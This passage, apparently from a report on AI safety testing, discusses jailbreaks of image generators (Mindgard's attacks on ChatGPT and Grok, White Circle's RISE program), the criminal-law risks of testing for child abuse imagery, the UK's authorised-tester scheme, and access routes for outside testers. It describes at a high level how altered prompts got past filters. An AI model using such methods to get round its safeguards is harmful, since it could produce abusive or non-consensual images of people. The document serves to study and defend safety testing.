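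In July, Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* said that the firm was still waiting for a satisfactory fix. It suggested that OpenAI had added a simple filter without changing the model's underlying tendencies. That would explain why slightly altered prompts got through, but an outsider who can only send queries can't confirm it.

Mindgard also disclosed that the prompt worked on various other models. It had reported the fault in Grok to xAI a month earlier and received an automated response the same day. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the attack still worked the weekend before Mindgard published. A shared reporting system could have alerted every affected developer in May, though it couldn't have made any of them respond.

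White Circle, the company behind the RISE attacks on image generators, also had no standard channel that reached everyone. Infobae reports that it shared its results with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts. White Circle said it would publish the attack program so that developers could repeat the tests, while the researchers kept the successful strategies and prompts private. This is a reasonable way to let others check the work without giving attackers a finished method, though anyone who runs the program can use it to look for new strategies.

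### Pictures that are a crime to make

A company's promise not to sue doesn't protect testers from a police investigation. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 would cover civil claims but not criminal ones. They warned that in some jurisdictions it can be a crime to knowingly ask a model for certain content, even for red teaming, and that the risk is greatest with image and video generators.

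Child sexual abuse images are the hardest case because a tester normally proves a failure by producing the forbidden output and saving it. With these images, both steps can be crimes, even if the child doesn't exist, and sending the evidence to the developer may be another. Of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material. FLARE-AI's own reporting process starts by asking whether the report involves it. If so, the system directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report.

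The risk can lead testers to stop early. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that with more time on the Grok attack, "you will find worse stuff that will trigger police at your door". Mindgard had already cut short its tests of ChatGPT.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy covers accessing computers to find and fix security flaws. It gives little protection to someone whose test has produced an illegal image, because the offence then lies in the image rather than the access. Longpre and colleagues asked governments for clear guidelines on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, for safe harbours. They noted that only a statute might guarantee testers protection, since a department can change its policy.

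Testers without permission to generate child sexual abuse images have to work indirectly. They can check a public training set against hashes of known abuse images, as the Stanford Internet Observatory did with LAION-5B. They can count the requests people make, as AI Forensics did with image tools that never produced anything. A developer could also test its request filter with the image generator disconnected, although its lawyers would still need to approve the test requests.

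Testers can also check whether a generator makes sexual images of fictional adults. If it readily does, and can also draw ordinary pictures of children, it may be able to combine the two. A filter might block that combination, but an indirect test can't show whether it does. Developers also can't be sure that a fix has worked if nobody may lawfully try the attack again.

### The UK's plan for authorised testers

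In November 2025 the British government proposed a way to make direct tests legal. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote that the law either blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce such images or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards failed or check that a fix worked.

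The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests for child abuse images. Hanson's amendments extended it to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and other child abuse material, such as advice on grooming. Ministers would be able to make regulations giving testers authorised by the Secretary of State a defence to specified offences. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) reports that the technology industry and child protection charities would be able to carry out the tests.

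The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The law firm DWF's guide for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), notes that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. Passing the Act did not itself authorise anyone to test, because under the scheme Hanson described, ministers must first make the regulations and then approve the testers. It is unclear whether they have done either. Until a tester has written approval, it is safest to assume that the ordinary criminal law applies.

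Several other rules affect British tests of image generators:

| Offence | Tests it could affect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, holding or supplying a tool for creating child abuse images | Retraining an open-weight generator to find its worst case | Passed, but listed as not yet in force |
| Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking for one | Trying to undress a real person in a photo | In force since 6 February 2026 |
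| Holding or publishing certain pornographic images, including ones that show strangulation | Keeping the pictures from a test | In force since 6 November 2026 |

The first offence is aimed at AI models optimised to make child abuse images, according to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It carries up to five years in prison. The wording is broad, however, because the "thing" a person makes or adapts can be a program, a file or a service. OpenAI estimated the dangers of gpt-oss by retraining it to be as harmful as possible. A British team that ran a similar test by retraining an image generator to make child abuse images might commit this offence as soon as it had adapted the model, before generating any images.

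The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes a defence for people who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Other defences protect the intelligence services and anyone who works for or assists Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its online safety work. A safety researcher might qualify for the first defence, but would have to prove it in court after being charged. Assisting Ofcom looks legally safer for an outside tester, if the regulator asks for help.

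Testing for fake nudes of adults is easier to do lawfully because adults can consent. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*, the offence applies when the person in the image hasn't consented and the creator doesn't reasonably believe that they have. In the museum app, a tester could photograph a colleague who has agreed to take part, tell the app that she is a stranger and ask it to put her in the nude painting. The app should refuse, just as it should for a real stranger, but nobody's rights are violated if it doesn't. Without her agreement, even a request that the app refused could be a problem.

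The third offence concerns the images testers keep. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence covers AI images if a reasonable person would think they showed real people, and that it applies to pictures made before the law took effect. Having a legitimate reason to hold an image is a defence. Labelled sets of unsafe pictures, like those used to measure how well automatic judges work, may well qualify for this defence, but a British team should record why it needs each set, who can see it and when it will be deleted.

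These provisions all concern images, except that the testing defence also covers material such as grooming advice. Hanson's amendments don't mention cloned voices, so a tester who wants to imitate a real person's voice would still need to check which other laws apply.

### Who chooses the tester

Permission to run a test is not the same as access to the model. The UK's defence would protect an authorised charity from prosecution, but nothing in Hanson's description obliges a developer to let the charity see a version without filters. Outside testers can get access in several ways, and the choice of route affects how independent they are:

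| Route | Who chooses the tester | What the tester can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Nobody | The released product | The developer can close the account |
| Researcher access programme | The developer | A released model, sometimes with deeper access | Applicants may never learn why they failed |
| Invited red team | The developer | Sometimes versions without safeguards | The developer may control what the public learns |
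| Approval by a university or non-profit (proposed) | The university or non-profit | Whatever the developer agrees to offer | The developer may leave out critical partners |
| Open-weight model | Nobody | The weights | Results may not apply to closed products |

An invitation from a developer can give testers more access, but it doesn't guarantee that the public will see detailed results. OpenAI's red teamers tested GPT-Live-1's speech without the surrounding filters, which outsiders couldn't have done, but the company's system card gave no failure rate for voice cloning. UK AISI and CAISI also had unusual access when they compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, which they tested with the outer safeguards switched off. They published the assessment themselves, but it covered hacking, not pictures or speech.

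Researcher access programmes can also favour people with contacts at the company. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get in. They acknowledge that a backlog of applications and too few staff to read them may have been part of the problem. A programme can end up with testers who mostly know the company's employees even if the company doesn't reject its critics on purpose.

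Developers have reasons to be selective about who tests their models. Their terms of service are meant to deter criminals, and a tester with deep access could leak the weights or trade secrets. But the risk of leaks is a weak reason to suspend somebody who only sends requests to a public product. Longpre and colleagues also point out that strict terms can discourage honest researchers from examining the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. Under the proposed safe harbour, a company could still close a criminal's account for breaking its terms.

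Denis Shilov, White Circle's founder, wants governments to require independent evaluation. According to Infobae, he told Ars Technica that the laboratories building these systems also assess their own safety, publish their own results and set their own standards. White Circle would probably gain customers from such a requirement, but the objection to companies assessing themselves doesn't depend on who raises it. A requirement would also have to specify who chooses and pays the evaluator, since a tester who relies on the developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.
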